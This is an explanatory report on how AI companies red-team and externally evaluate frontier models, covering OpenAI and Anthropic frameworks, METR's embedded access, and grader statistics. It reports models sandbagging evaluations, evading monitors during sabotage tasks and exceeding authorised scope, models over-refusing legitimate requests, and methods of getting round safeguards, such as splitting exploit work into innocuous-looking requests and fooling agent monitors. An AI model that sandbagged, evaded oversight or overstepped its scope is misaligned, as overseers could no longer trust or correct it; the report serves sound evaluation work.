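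It is harder to judge whether OpenAI kept to its own framework. In 2025 it wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) still described that update as future work, while the Astra projects that met the new security requirements continued. The company's September announcements refer to the framework without mentioning a new version. OpenAI could argue that its August security requirements were the safeguards it had promised to specify. But it wrote the standard, ran the tests and decided that Astra had passed, and the announcements do not include the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation.

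OpenAI released Astra despite a troubling test result. The company's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, disclosed that Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected when testers pushed it to evade its monitors. The model could also sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI noted that testers had mostly instructed the model to do this, and that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety restrictions overall. The finding still matters for release decisions because a model that can hide its abilities could also score low on the tests used to check for them.

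Later in September, test results seem to have contributed to OpenAI's decision to withhold another model. Reuters, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, wrote that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. None of the abilities OpenAI tracks under its framework directly covers this behaviour, so a finding can affect a release even when no model has crossed a new capability threshold. However, the case is weak evidence of the testers' everyday influence, because OpenAI was under unusual scrutiny after that summer's security incidents and the same result might have carried less weight a year earlier.

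### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

When Anthropic held back Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it had publicly committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards in place. The company removed that commitment when it rewrote its policy on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic described the reason as a collective action problem. The overall danger depends on what every developer does, so if a careful company paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. The careful company would also lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. It now separates the measures it expects to take whatever its competitors do from the stronger measures it recommends for the whole industry. Its own plans include a public roadmap of safety goals, although GovAI's *Anthropic’s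 RSP v3.0* notes that the company does not treat those goals as hard commitments.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. In that case, Anthropic must delay until it matches their protections. "Highly capable" means roughly that a model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI had dramatically accelerated AI progress. In April 2026 the company clarified that it could also choose to pause in other circumstances.

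OpenAI had introduced a related exception in April 2025 (*OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements*, 2025). OpenAI may lower its own requirements if a rival releases a model with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

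Anthropic's reasoning has some merit, because a pause by one company would not stop the others. But every company can use the same argument, and if they all do, none of them has to stop. The change also weakens the position of Anthropic's testers. Under the old policy, the company had to hold back a model if there was evidence that it had crossed a threshold without adequate safeguards. Now, given the same evidence, Anthropic usually has to analyse the risk and explain why it is going ahead. However, staff may find it easier to report that a model has crossed a threshold when the report no longer stops the whole company.

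### Time to test

Time pressure can weaken a test before any executive sees the result, as Anthropic has documented in its own work. In October 2024 the company extended the interval between comprehensive evaluations from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to put frequent testing ahead of thoroughness and better methods. Anthropic also admitted that one round had finished three days late, and that some tests had lacked basic elicitation, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought the tests were unlikely to have badly underestimated the models' capabilities.

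In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test recent models, compared with months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automation. Heidecke, then head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI similarly wrote in its framework that month that more frequent releases required evaluations that could keep up, with occasional deeper investigations to check them. Automation can save time on a fixed test, but it is less clear that it can replace weeks of open-ended work by a specialist who does not yet know what to look for.

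### What practitioners in China described

Company documents seldom record what happens when colleagues dislike a finding. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, asked about this in interviews with 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work. They recruited participants through professional and social networks, including LinkedIn and WeChat, and through referrals from earlier participants. They used the first two interviews to refine the questions, and the other 15 averaged 46 minutes. Two researchers coded the transcripts separately before the team agreed on common themes. The participants included company employees, contractors, university researchers and people on government projects. Their fields ranged from online shopping to psychological therapy, and more than half had been red teaming for less than a year.

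Ren and colleagues called one obstacle *organisational resistance*. Testing usually began after the software was finished, and sometimes just before release, so a serious finding meant expensive changes. One participant's manager hinted on the fifth day of testing that the red team should let the blue team, the defenders, win. Another participant's team found that a weather-prediction system could fabricate disaster warnings and pause the sensors. Leaders at first thought the fabricated warnings might make good promotional material on social media. When the team exposed architectural flaws that the defenders could not fix, the leaders were furious and told the testers to stop.

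*Organisational inertia* occurs when a red team finds little because its working habits limit its search. Testers who worked closely with developers learned how the developers had trained the model and tended to look for faults along the same lines. A manager told another team to avoid attacks already documented online, assuming engineers would have fixed them, although regression testing exists to check whether they have.

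The researchers used the term *organisational mediocracy* to mean doing just enough to satisfy a regulator. Some participants spent their time checking whether a chatbot would produce words from a list of banned terms, which in one government project had 4,000 to 5,000 entries. An engineer at an online shopping company said the company did not want to be the least compliant firm in AI safety, but would "aim to be the second least".

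The testers also tended to have little standing. In one government project, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers on the defending side, and in another, the red team was made up entirely of part-time interns. Ren and colleagues recommend starting red teaming early in development, when findings are easier to act on, and learning more about the people who will use the product.

These results do not show how common such problems are at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The sample was small, the researchers did not name the employers, and several participants worked at universities. Keyword lists also reflect Chinese regulation. A junior contractor testing a shopping app has much less protection than a member of the Frontier Red Team, whose leader speaks publicly for the company and whose doubts have delayed a release.

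Resistance seems the most likely of the three to carry over, because a late finding is expensive for any company with a launch date. Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group is meant to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. That is sensible, but it means testers have to justify the disruption they cause. OpenAI's exception for less careful rivals slightly resembles mediocracy, since a company that promises only to stay safer than a competitor has tied its standard to that competitor's.

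There is also some evidence of inertia. Anthropic's 2026 goal of catching up with its bug bounty suggests that its own staff had not been finding everything that outsiders could.

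## When do companies bring in outsiders, and on what terms?

Companies usually bring in outsiders before they release a model, because their own staff lack some expertise or because the public has little reason to trust a company's judgement of its own product. For years the companies set almost all the terms. They chose the testers, decided which version of the model the testers saw, and controlled much of what the testers could publish. In October 2026 Anthropic loosened that control by giving six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, access close to that of its own staff. Three weeks later METR published its findings on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic had removed much of the evidence.

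### How OpenAI designs an external test

Ahmad and colleagues describe four purposes of external testing at OpenAI: discovering new risks, looking for ways round safeguards, adding expertise that the company lacks, and involving independent people in the assessment. The imitated voice in GPT-4o was a new risk, and the visual synonyms were a way round DALL-E's safeguards. For expertise, OpenAI asked scientists to examine how well its o1 models could develop protocols for biological experiments. Independence is harder to supply because OpenAI selects, pays and instructs the outside testers, though Ahmad and colleagues expect them to reduce "real or perceived conflicts of interest". They conclude that red teaming also needs thresholds specified by someone outside the company.

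OpenAI's staff choose the first subjects to test, because they have seen the early evaluation results and know which abilities they expect to improve. Ideally, they attach a question or hypothesis to each subject about what might go wrong, for whom, and who would cause it. In cybersecurity, for example, they might ask whether the model changes how fast an attack can be carried out, how much it costs or how much expertise it requires. The outside testers can then narrow or widen the list.

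OpenAI recruits testers according to the subjects it wants tested. For GPT-4 it gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and the model's capacity to act autonomously and seek power. For DALL-E 3 it was more concerned with misleading pictures and bias. For o1, testing covered jailbreaks, requests for help in planning attacks, the natural sciences and AI research, according to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024). OpenAI also considers testers' age, gender, education, location and languages, since a tester who knows a country's politics may recognise harm that someone in San Francisco would miss.

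OpenAI (2023) invited experts to join a standing Red Teaming Network so that it would not have to recruit from scratch before every launch. It wanted people from fields as different as chemistry, child safety and linguistics, and did not require experience with AI. Members could contribute as little as five hours a year. OpenAI decided who worked on which project, and warned applicants not to expect to test every new model.

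Five hours may be enough for a chemist to judge whether an answer about chemistry is good enough to be dangerous, but it is very little time to learn how to get a good answer from a model that tends to refuse. The biosecurity experts in Anthropic's 2023 project had far longer.

Testers receive instructions that describe the model, its known limits and any safeguards, and list the most important risks. When OpenAI wants testers to explore freely, it keeps the instructions open-ended. For more structured tests, it sets the subject, the threat model and the format of the results in advance.

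The interface also affects what testers find. An API lets them send many prompts automatically, while the consumer product shows them what an ordinary user would see. OpenAI has also built feedback platforms that display several responses side by side and ask set questions about them. An open chat window encourages testers to explore, which helps them find unexpected behaviour. A labelling tool directs them to specific tasks and gives the company more structured data.

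A typical report contains the prompt, the response, the type of problem, a severity rating, and the tester's reasons for the rating. The reasons are useful because two experts can both rate an answer "medium" while worrying about different things. This format suits a single question and answer better than a long conversation or a model that operates other software, where many small steps may combine to cause harm. Ahmad and colleagues accept that the format will have to change.

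OpenAI then decides whether each example breaks one of its policies and, if no policy applies, whether to write one. Testers sometimes disagree with the company about what counts as safe behaviour, and then the company's view prevails.

### What each level of access reveals

Ahmad and colleagues distinguish four levels of access. At the earliest level, testers use a snapshot of the model without safeguards. They can spot an ability as it emerges, while the company still has time to plan its defences. But the snapshot has often not been through post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a useful assistant, so it is harder to use and generally does not show everything the finished model will be able to do. If it answers a chemist's question poorly, it may lack the knowledge or may not have learned to answer questions well.

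At the next stage, testers get an unreleased model with some safeguards, such as trained refusals. They can now probe those refusals and any abilities that post-training has added, but they cannot tell how safe the finished product will be because the filters around the model are still missing.

The third level adds those filters, so testers can find out whether the system catches requests that the model itself fails to refuse. This version may still lack the account monitoring that would detect a customer repeatedly making the same suspicious request.

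Only the deployed product contains the full system, including the monitoring and any connected tools. Testing it gives the most realistic picture of the remaining risk, but by then users already have access to the model.

A more realistic test therefore leaves the company less time to act on a finding. Early findings can also go out of date, since the company may have changed the model before anyone reads the report. Testers of dangerous abilities most need a fully trained model that does not refuse, and none of the four levels quite provides one. The preview of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Anthropic's biology trials came close. Ahmad and colleagues say that their list is not exhaustive and that thorough elicitation may require deeper access.

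METR's predecessor, a team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), had run into this limit with GPT-4. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes the team's view that it could not reliably judge the model's risky abilities without testing the final version and doing its own fine-tuning (further training to bring out particular abilities). Without those experiments, a reassuring result was only weak evidence about the model OpenAI was going to release.

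### Experts, contractors, institutes and non-profits

External testers work on very different terms. An individual expert in OpenAI's network is paid to work on questions that OpenAI has mostly chosen. A specialist contractor may build a whole set of tests, and may work with a model that has had its usual safeguards removed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that models normally run without their release safeguards in cybersecurity evaluations, including those an outside partner built and misconfigured. A contractor that depends on repeat business has a reason to please the developer, although it also has a reputation to protect.

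Government institutes bring public money and their own tests. In 2024 the US and UK AI Safety Institutes jointly tested an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reported that the model completed 90 per cent of non-expert cybersecurity tasks and 36 per cent of apprentice-level ones. It did worse than human experts on biological research questions, but beat them in some cases when it had specialised software. The institutes also used jailbreaks to get answers that the safeguards should have blocked, and published this finding, which few individual testers could have done under a confidentiality agreement. But the institutes relied on Anthropic for access, because it took part under a voluntary agreement.

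Non-profit evaluators rely on donors and on the companies' cooperation. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. In its early years it had also accepted computing credits from companies whose models it studied. Under the criteria in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), an independent evaluator should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

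The table shows typical arrangements. The details depend on each agreement.

| Outsider | Who pays | Who chooses the questions | Who may publish | Access without safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual experts | The developer | Mostly the developer; experts can suggest changes | Mostly the developer, often in a system card | In some campaigns |
| Specialist contractors | The developer | The developer, though the contractor may design the tests | Depends on the contract | Yes, in some cybersecurity evaluations |
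| Government institutes | Taxpayers | The institute, within a voluntary agreement | The institute, as in 2024 | Depends on the agreement; the 2024 test included safeguards |
| Non-profit evaluators such as METR | Mainly donors | Agreed with the developer | The evaluator, subject to the developer's redactions | Depends on the agreement |

### Secrecy, pay and distress

OpenAI paid members of its network per project and asked them to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Some of the work would remain confidential indefinitely. Members could still publish their own research, and the company noted that it had published many red-team findings itself. Those published findings help readers of a system card, but a tester who thinks the card understates a finding usually can't say so publicly.

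There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. A jailbreak known to only one tester becomes much more dangerous once it is on the internet. Testers may also have research or business interests of their own, and Ahmad and colleagues worry that early access gives them an unfair advantage over people who must wait for the release. An agreement can limit both problems, but it can also keep embarrassing results private, and it is difficult to tell from outside which purpose it serves.

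METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 was subject to a milder form of control. The published report omitted details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report METR sent to OpenAI. Lucas Sato, answering questions for METR, wrote that these omissions didn't change the conclusions or the tone. He also thought it reasonable for the company to review a public report that METR did not intend as formal oversight.

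A red teamer has to think like an abuser or a terrorist and then read what the model produces. Ahmad and colleagues warn that this can cause psychological harm, especially to people from marginalised groups, who may spend the day prompting a model to insult them. They recommend mental health support, fair pay and informed consent. Informed consent is difficult in open-ended testing because nobody knows beforehand what the model will produce. Support is also harder to arrange for someone who works a few hours a year and may develop symptoms after the project ends. In its call for applicants, OpenAI promised payment but gave no rate and did not mention mental health.

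### Testing without an invitation

Many outsiders never sign an agreement with the developer. They buy an account, test the released product, and risk losing the account for breaking the terms of service. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argued that this risk discourages useful research. Leading companies' terms prohibited requests that safety researchers need to make, and companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning or a chance to appeal.

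The paper proposed two protections. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to take legal action against researchers who acted in good faith and followed its rules for disclosing vulnerabilities. Under a technical safe harbour, the company would not suspend these researchers' accounts for doing the research. A legal promise alone would not help much if an automated system closed a researcher's account during the project.

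A criminal could claim to be a researcher, and a company can't tell the two apart by their prompts, since both may ask for the same forbidden thing. Longpre and colleagues suggested that companies let trusted universities or non-profits decide who qualifies, or give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal. Independent vetting would also address favouritism. They report a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI made it easier to get into the company's access programmes.

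The paper's account of the harm rests largely on informal discussions among its authors and their colleagues, so it cannot show how much research the companies have deterred. But the mechanism is plausible. The paper also describes a subtler effect, where researchers may study mild problems rather than serious ones because studying serious ones would put their accounts at risk.

Security researchers faced similar threats for years. In 2022 the US Department of Justice issued guidance that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. The guidance covers criminal charges but not companies' terms of service, which only the companies can change. Bug bounties help only with targets the company has chosen. The 2026 arrangements for embedded evaluators do not help uninvited researchers, because companies choose those evaluators too.

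### METR moves into Anthropic

METR had worked closely with AI companies for some time before Anthropic gave its staff desks. In a pilot exercise in February and March 2026, it assessed the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text.

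During that period a METR researcher also spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that watches its AI agents for serious misbehaviour. The researcher played a misbehaving model and managed to disable or fool the monitors with modest effort. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) adds that Anthropic would have caught the attempt almost at once if it had also been monitoring the researcher's notes and brainstorming, so METR thought current models would find it very hard to do the same. An outsider with only a customer account could not have run this test.

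Anthropic also gave METR private material so that it could review the company's reports on its own models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) compared the full report with the redacted public version and found that it generally presented its evidence clearly. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), from May, was more critical. It said the report did not adequately support Anthropic's claim that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. An outside reviewer could therefore disagree with the company publicly, at least about the quality of its argument.

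In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed going further, with a commitment to give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges objected that Anthropic could revoke METR's authority at any time, which a bank cannot do to its regulator.

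Anthropic announced the terms on 15 October. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated Reuters story, the six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly question a redaction without revealing what the company removed. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues.

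Most evaluators get much less than employee-like access. Anthropic plans a basic tier for narrow investigations, in which evaluators need its approval to publish their results, and a middle tier, in which they get more information and can publish without approval. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, started in the basic tier by reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic was also working on an arrangement with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, that would include adversarial testing. In October METR was the only evaluator with employee-like access.

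### Two reviews of the same report

METR reviewed two other parts of the August Risk Report, and the results show how much the terms matter. Anthropic used the 186-page report to raise its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

The first review, published on 20 October, was Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The reviewers called their work relatively lightweight. They had agreed to do the review before Anthropic announced its new terms, and they worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. After Anthropic commented, the reviewers changed some wording and a point of method but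 none of their conclusions. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, wrote in a headline that METR questioned the methodology but agreed that the risk was low.

Anthropic arranged this scrutiny itself. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request an outside review of a Risk Report, but had not done so for the August report when Zvi discussed it in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

The other review followed on 5 November and drew on far more material. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It disagreed with Anthropic in finding it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research in the company's own safety policy. An outsider with only the public report would have struggled to make that case.

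METR published a longer study alongside the review. Its staff had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October with access to training data on internal models, forecasts and interviews. According to Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. ("RSI" means recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) They attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research.

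Readers cannot check much of this. METR published its overall conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted a large part of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that would help other developers. METR listed the important evidence and showed which items it could discuss. It acknowledges, in a German translation published by uncutnews.ch as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. Much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

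The October review had worse formal terms, since Anthropic could have stopped it, but it was published without redactions. The November study went much deeper, but its published version omits much of the evidence. This is partly because an evaluator who sees more secrets has more to leave out. Anthropic's redaction rights for the November study also seem broader than those it had announced three weeks earlier, because it could remove any non-public information, not only narrowly defined categories. METR had begun the work in August, so an older agreement may explain the difference.

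Giving outsiders access can have effects that don't appear in any report. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic's staff noticed a set that their own search for security incidents had missed, and it contained another incident. They might have found it anyway, but preparing to share transcripts with outsiders gave them a reason to look.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that AI companies seldom make structured, standardised claims about the risk of losing control of their models. This often leaves auditors without a definite claim to check, a problem that better terms cannot solve. The science is also too young to have settled methods. An embedded evaluator can verify whether Anthropic ran a test it had promised, but often has to use judgement to decide what the result means.

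### OpenAI's promise and the White House accord

OpenAI promised a similar arrangement after Amodei's proposal. Reuters reported in October that both OpenAI and Anthropic had sought considerable control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic then became more flexible in its talks with evaluators. OpenAI had brought in evaluators by the time it released GPT-6.2 Astra later that autumn, but Zvi described them in *AI #195* as only "somewhat embedded". METR had meanwhile red-teamed the system OpenAI uses to monitor AI agents inside the company, and Zvi concluded in *AI #192* that OpenAI still had work to do on it.

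On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which each pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord also covers internal controls and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It is voluntary, so a company that broke its pledge would face embarrassment rather than a legal penalty. Anthropic cited both the accord and Amodei's earlier commitment when it announced METR's access two weeks after the signing.

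## How does a one-off finding become a repeatable evaluation?

Anthropic and OpenAI have described similar methods for turning red-team findings into evaluations. Experts explore a stated threat, staff standardise the prompts that worked, a language model writes variants of them, and a grader scores the replies. The hardest parts are defining failure, accounting for the grader's mistakes, and noticing when a large sample contains little independent evidence.

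### From expert probing to standard prompts

Anthropic described the steps in its 2024 post on red teaming. Subject experts first write a detailed description of the threat, then try approaches that seem likely to make the model produce it. As they learn which approaches work, they refine their prompts and use them more consistently. A language model can then write hundreds or thousands of variations, much faster than people could. Anthropic had already used this method for national security risks and election integrity. Staff can run the resulting set of prompts again on every new model, which can give red teaming the "compounding value" Anthropic wanted.

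The threat model determines what the later evaluation should measure. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic and its experts also used their 2023 biology project to identify the barriers that keep people from doing harm, and "diagnostic tasks" that indicate whether a model can overcome them. If amateurs usually fail because they can't work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure, a good diagnostic task is to find the fault in one. Anthropic uses a test of this kind for virology, built by SecureBio. A model's score on many such problems is better evidence of whether it can overcome the barrier than a transcript in which it sounds knowledgeable.

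Variants of a prompt should differ in wording, language or the user's stated reason, but keep whatever made the original work. If a language model rewrites a deceptive request so politely that the deception disappears, the new prompt tests something else. Someone therefore has to read at least a sample of the variants before the developer counts the results.

Ahmad and colleagues add a financial reason for converting findings into evaluations. Human red teaming takes a lot of time and money, and smaller organisations may not be able to afford it at scale, so it makes sense to reuse what the testers produce. Their prompts can serve as seeds for an evaluation, and a developer can later use their judgements of the model's replies to check an automatic grader.

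### Three conversions at OpenAI

Open-ended red teaming of the image generator DALL-E 3 exposed weaknesses involving misleading pictures, sexually explicit images and images of self-harm. OpenAI chose some narrower topics within these areas and had GPT-4 write more prompts, using the testers' prompts as seeds. When someone requests an image, a language model writes the prompt that DALL-E 3 receives. OpenAI also used GPT-4 to check that this language model had either refused a forbidden request or rewritten it enough to comply with the policy. Grading text is much cheaper than having people look at pictures, but it can't catch an innocent-looking prompt that still produces a bad image.

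Findings like GPT-4's text encoding are among the easiest to turn into repeatable evaluations. One model encrypts or compresses a passage, and another tries to recover it. A program can then compare the result with the original, without anyone having to decide whether the passage itself is harmful.

GPT-4o's imitation of users' voices was harder to measure. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) explains that the company adapted existing text evaluations by turning the written questions into speech, and normally scored only the words of the reply. A correct answer in the user's own voice would have received full marks, so OpenAI built a separate classifier that compares the model's voice with the chosen preset and cuts off the reply if the two don't match.

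OpenAI tested this classifier on other preset voices, on clips in which the model had used a voice from the prompt, and on various human recordings. The classifier caught every meaningful deviation. The red team's data also included the voices of more than 100 outside testers, who spoke 45 languages between them. Ahmad and colleagues write that this range of voices and accents helped OpenAI create evaluations of whether GPT-4o answers and refuses consistently for different speakers.

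### The same route in 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (one model with two levels of safeguards) describes how the company now tests longer conversations. Its policy experts write a specification of a simulated user's character, aims and tactics. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, plays that user while the new model answers. Anthropic grades each conversation against a subject-specific rubric and reports the share in which the new model behaved appropriately throughout.

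The card, dated 1 September, introduced a new set of these tests on influence operations, meaning covert attempts to manipulate public opinion. The set has sixteen scenarios, each producing ten different conversations. In one scenario the user wants a network of fictitious citizens to post on real platforms, and in another the user wants profiles of dissidents. The simulated users reveal their deceptive purpose gradually, and some requests look like routine work, such as debugging code or sorting posts.

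Here the seed is a description of a person, whereas in OpenAI's DALL-E 3 tests it was a prompt that had worked. The simulated user can respond to what the model says, which a fixed prompt can't do. But no two models get quite the same conversation, so a small difference in their scores may come from what the simulated user happened to say.

Anthropic's policy experts also read the transcripts. In one influence-operations test, the model helped with the legitimate messages for a social media campaign but refused to write the coordinated posting schedule that would have made the accounts look independent. In other transcripts, they noticed that the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier in the conversation. An observation like that can become the subject of the next evaluation.

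### What counts as a failure

A model's score depends partly on how the developer defines failure. In the new influence-operations tests, for example, partial help towards a harmful outcome counts as a failure even if the model does not complete the request. A more lenient rule would have given the same conversations a higher score.

Anthropic's tests of single requests, which cover 16 policy areas in seven languages, show the effect of strict grading. Without the safety instructions that Anthropic's consumer app adds, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response to 94.67 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 96.34 per cent for Claude Opus 5. Most of the gap came from questions about illegal drugs. In one case the model declined to name a dose for injection but then explained how to make injecting safer. Many of the replies that Anthropic marked as failures actively discouraged drug use but contained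 procedural detail.

Anthropic deliberately grades these tests conservatively to catch more kinds of possible failure. This is sensible for finding problems, but it makes the score a poor estimate of how often the model does harm. A drug-treatment worker, for example, might consider some of the replies marked as failures good advice. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi suspected that when the next model lost points on such tests, the rubric was often wrong and the model right, but he did not count the cases.

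An evaluation's results also depend on whether requests are graded separately or as a whole project. Trajectory Labs, a contractor, spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards and reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed them and concluded that its policy allowed what the model had done. In ten of them, the testers had divided the task into requests that each looked defensive or educational on its own. Four of those ten led to a working exploit, with help from a weaker model. Grading each request separately would yield no failures here, while grading the whole project might yield four.

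A model that refused everything would get full marks on a test made up only of harmful requests, so developers add requests that the model should answer. For GPT-4o, OpenAI measured whether the model refused to identify private people by their voices and whether it still identified famous quotations. Between an early version and the released one, correct refusals rose from 83 to 98 per cent and correct answers from 70 to 83 per cent. The released model still refused about one in six of the requests it should have answered.

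### Checking the grader: an invented example

Suppose testers find 20 different ways to get the finished answer out of the school's tutoring chatbot described earlier, which should only give hints (all the numbers in this example are invented). A language model writes 50 variants of each, which makes 1,000 prompts. The developer sends them all to the chatbot, and an automatic grader flags 60 of the replies, or 6 per cent.

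Some of those flags will be mistakes, and the grader will have missed some failures. To find out how many, teachers label a separate set of replies by hand, and the developer runs the grader on them. It catches 90 of the 100 replies that gave the answer away, so its *sensitivity* is 90 per cent. It also wrongly flags 10 of 500 acceptable replies, so its *false-positive rate* is 2 per cent. The developer can now correct the result:

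failure rate = (share flagged − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

= (0.06 − 0.02) ÷ (0.90 − 0.02) ≈ 0.045, or 4.5 per cent

The grader would flag about 2 per cent of the chatbot's replies if the chatbot never failed, and about 90 per cent if it always failed. The observed 6 per cent is 4 points into that 88-point range, so the formula estimates that about 45 replies actually gave the answer away. The grader flagged about 41 of these and wrongly flagged about 19 others.

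When failures are rare, the correction depends heavily on the false-positive rate. Ten mistakes in 500 acceptable replies are compatible with a true rate of about 1 to 3.6 per cent. The chatbot's corrected failure rate would be 5.6 per cent at the lower end and 2.8 per cent at the upper end. Labelling more than 500 acceptable replies would narrow that range. The labelled replies also have to resemble those in the test, since a grader that recognises a finished answer in algebra may not recognise one in geometry.

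Companies sometimes report *precision* instead, which is the share of flagged items that are real failures. OpenAI reported a precision of 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages for the GPT-4o voice classifier. Precision depends on how common failures are. The tutoring grader wrongly flags only 2 per cent of acceptable replies, but nearly a third of its flags are wrong because acceptable replies outnumber failures by about 20 to one. GPT-4o rarely deviated from its preset voice, and if deviations were more common in OpenAI's test set than in ordinary use, the classifier's precision would be lower in the product. OpenAI acknowledged that the classifier was ending more non-English conversations than necessary.

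A grader may also score some models more leniently than others. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 grade transcripts of unacceptable behaviour, sometimes telling it that Claude had produced them and sometimes that another company's model had. It scored the same transcript more favourably when told that Claude had produced it, but only by about 0.1 points on a ten-point scale. A larger bias could distort comparisons between companies, so it is safer to check a grader separately on each model's replies.

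### When a test finds no failures

Suppose the developer fixes the chatbot and runs the 1,000 prompts again. This time teachers read every reply and find no failures. Reading them all is worthwhile because the automatic grader would probably still flag about 20 acceptable replies and might miss a real failure.

Dividing 3 by the number of trials, as in the earlier example of GPT-4o's voice, gives a 95 per cent confidence upper limit of 0.3 per cent for the true failure rate. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. The rule works because, if each reply fails with probability p, the chance of n clean replies in a row is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5 per cent when n times p is about 3.

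The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, but they are not. One of the testers' tricks was to ask for a "worked example" with the same numbers as the homework. If the chatbot resists this trick in one wording, it will probably resist it in many of the other 49. The *intra-group correlation* measures how similar results within a group are. It is 0 if variants of the same trick are no more alike in their results than variants of different tricks, and 1 if all 50 variants of each trick succeed or fail together. At 1, the 1,000 prompts provide only 20 separate pieces of evidence.

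With a correlation of 0.2, the developer can calculate an effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would be about as informative:

effective sample = number of prompts ÷ (1 + (variants per finding − 1) × correlation)

= 1,000 ÷ (1 + 49 × 0.2) = 1,000 ÷ 10.8 ≈ 93

Each prompt partly repeats the 49 others in its group, so the formula reduces the total to 93. The rule of three then gives an upper limit on the failure rate of 3 ÷ 93, or about 3 per cent. Finding no failures is still encouraging, but the limit is roughly ten times higher than it first appeared.

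The next table keeps the correlation at 0.2 and changes the design of the test.

| Findings | Variants of each | Total prompts | Effective sample | Upper limit if nothing fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 93 | 3.2% |
| 20 | 200 | 4,000 | 98 | 3.1% |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 357 | 0.8% |

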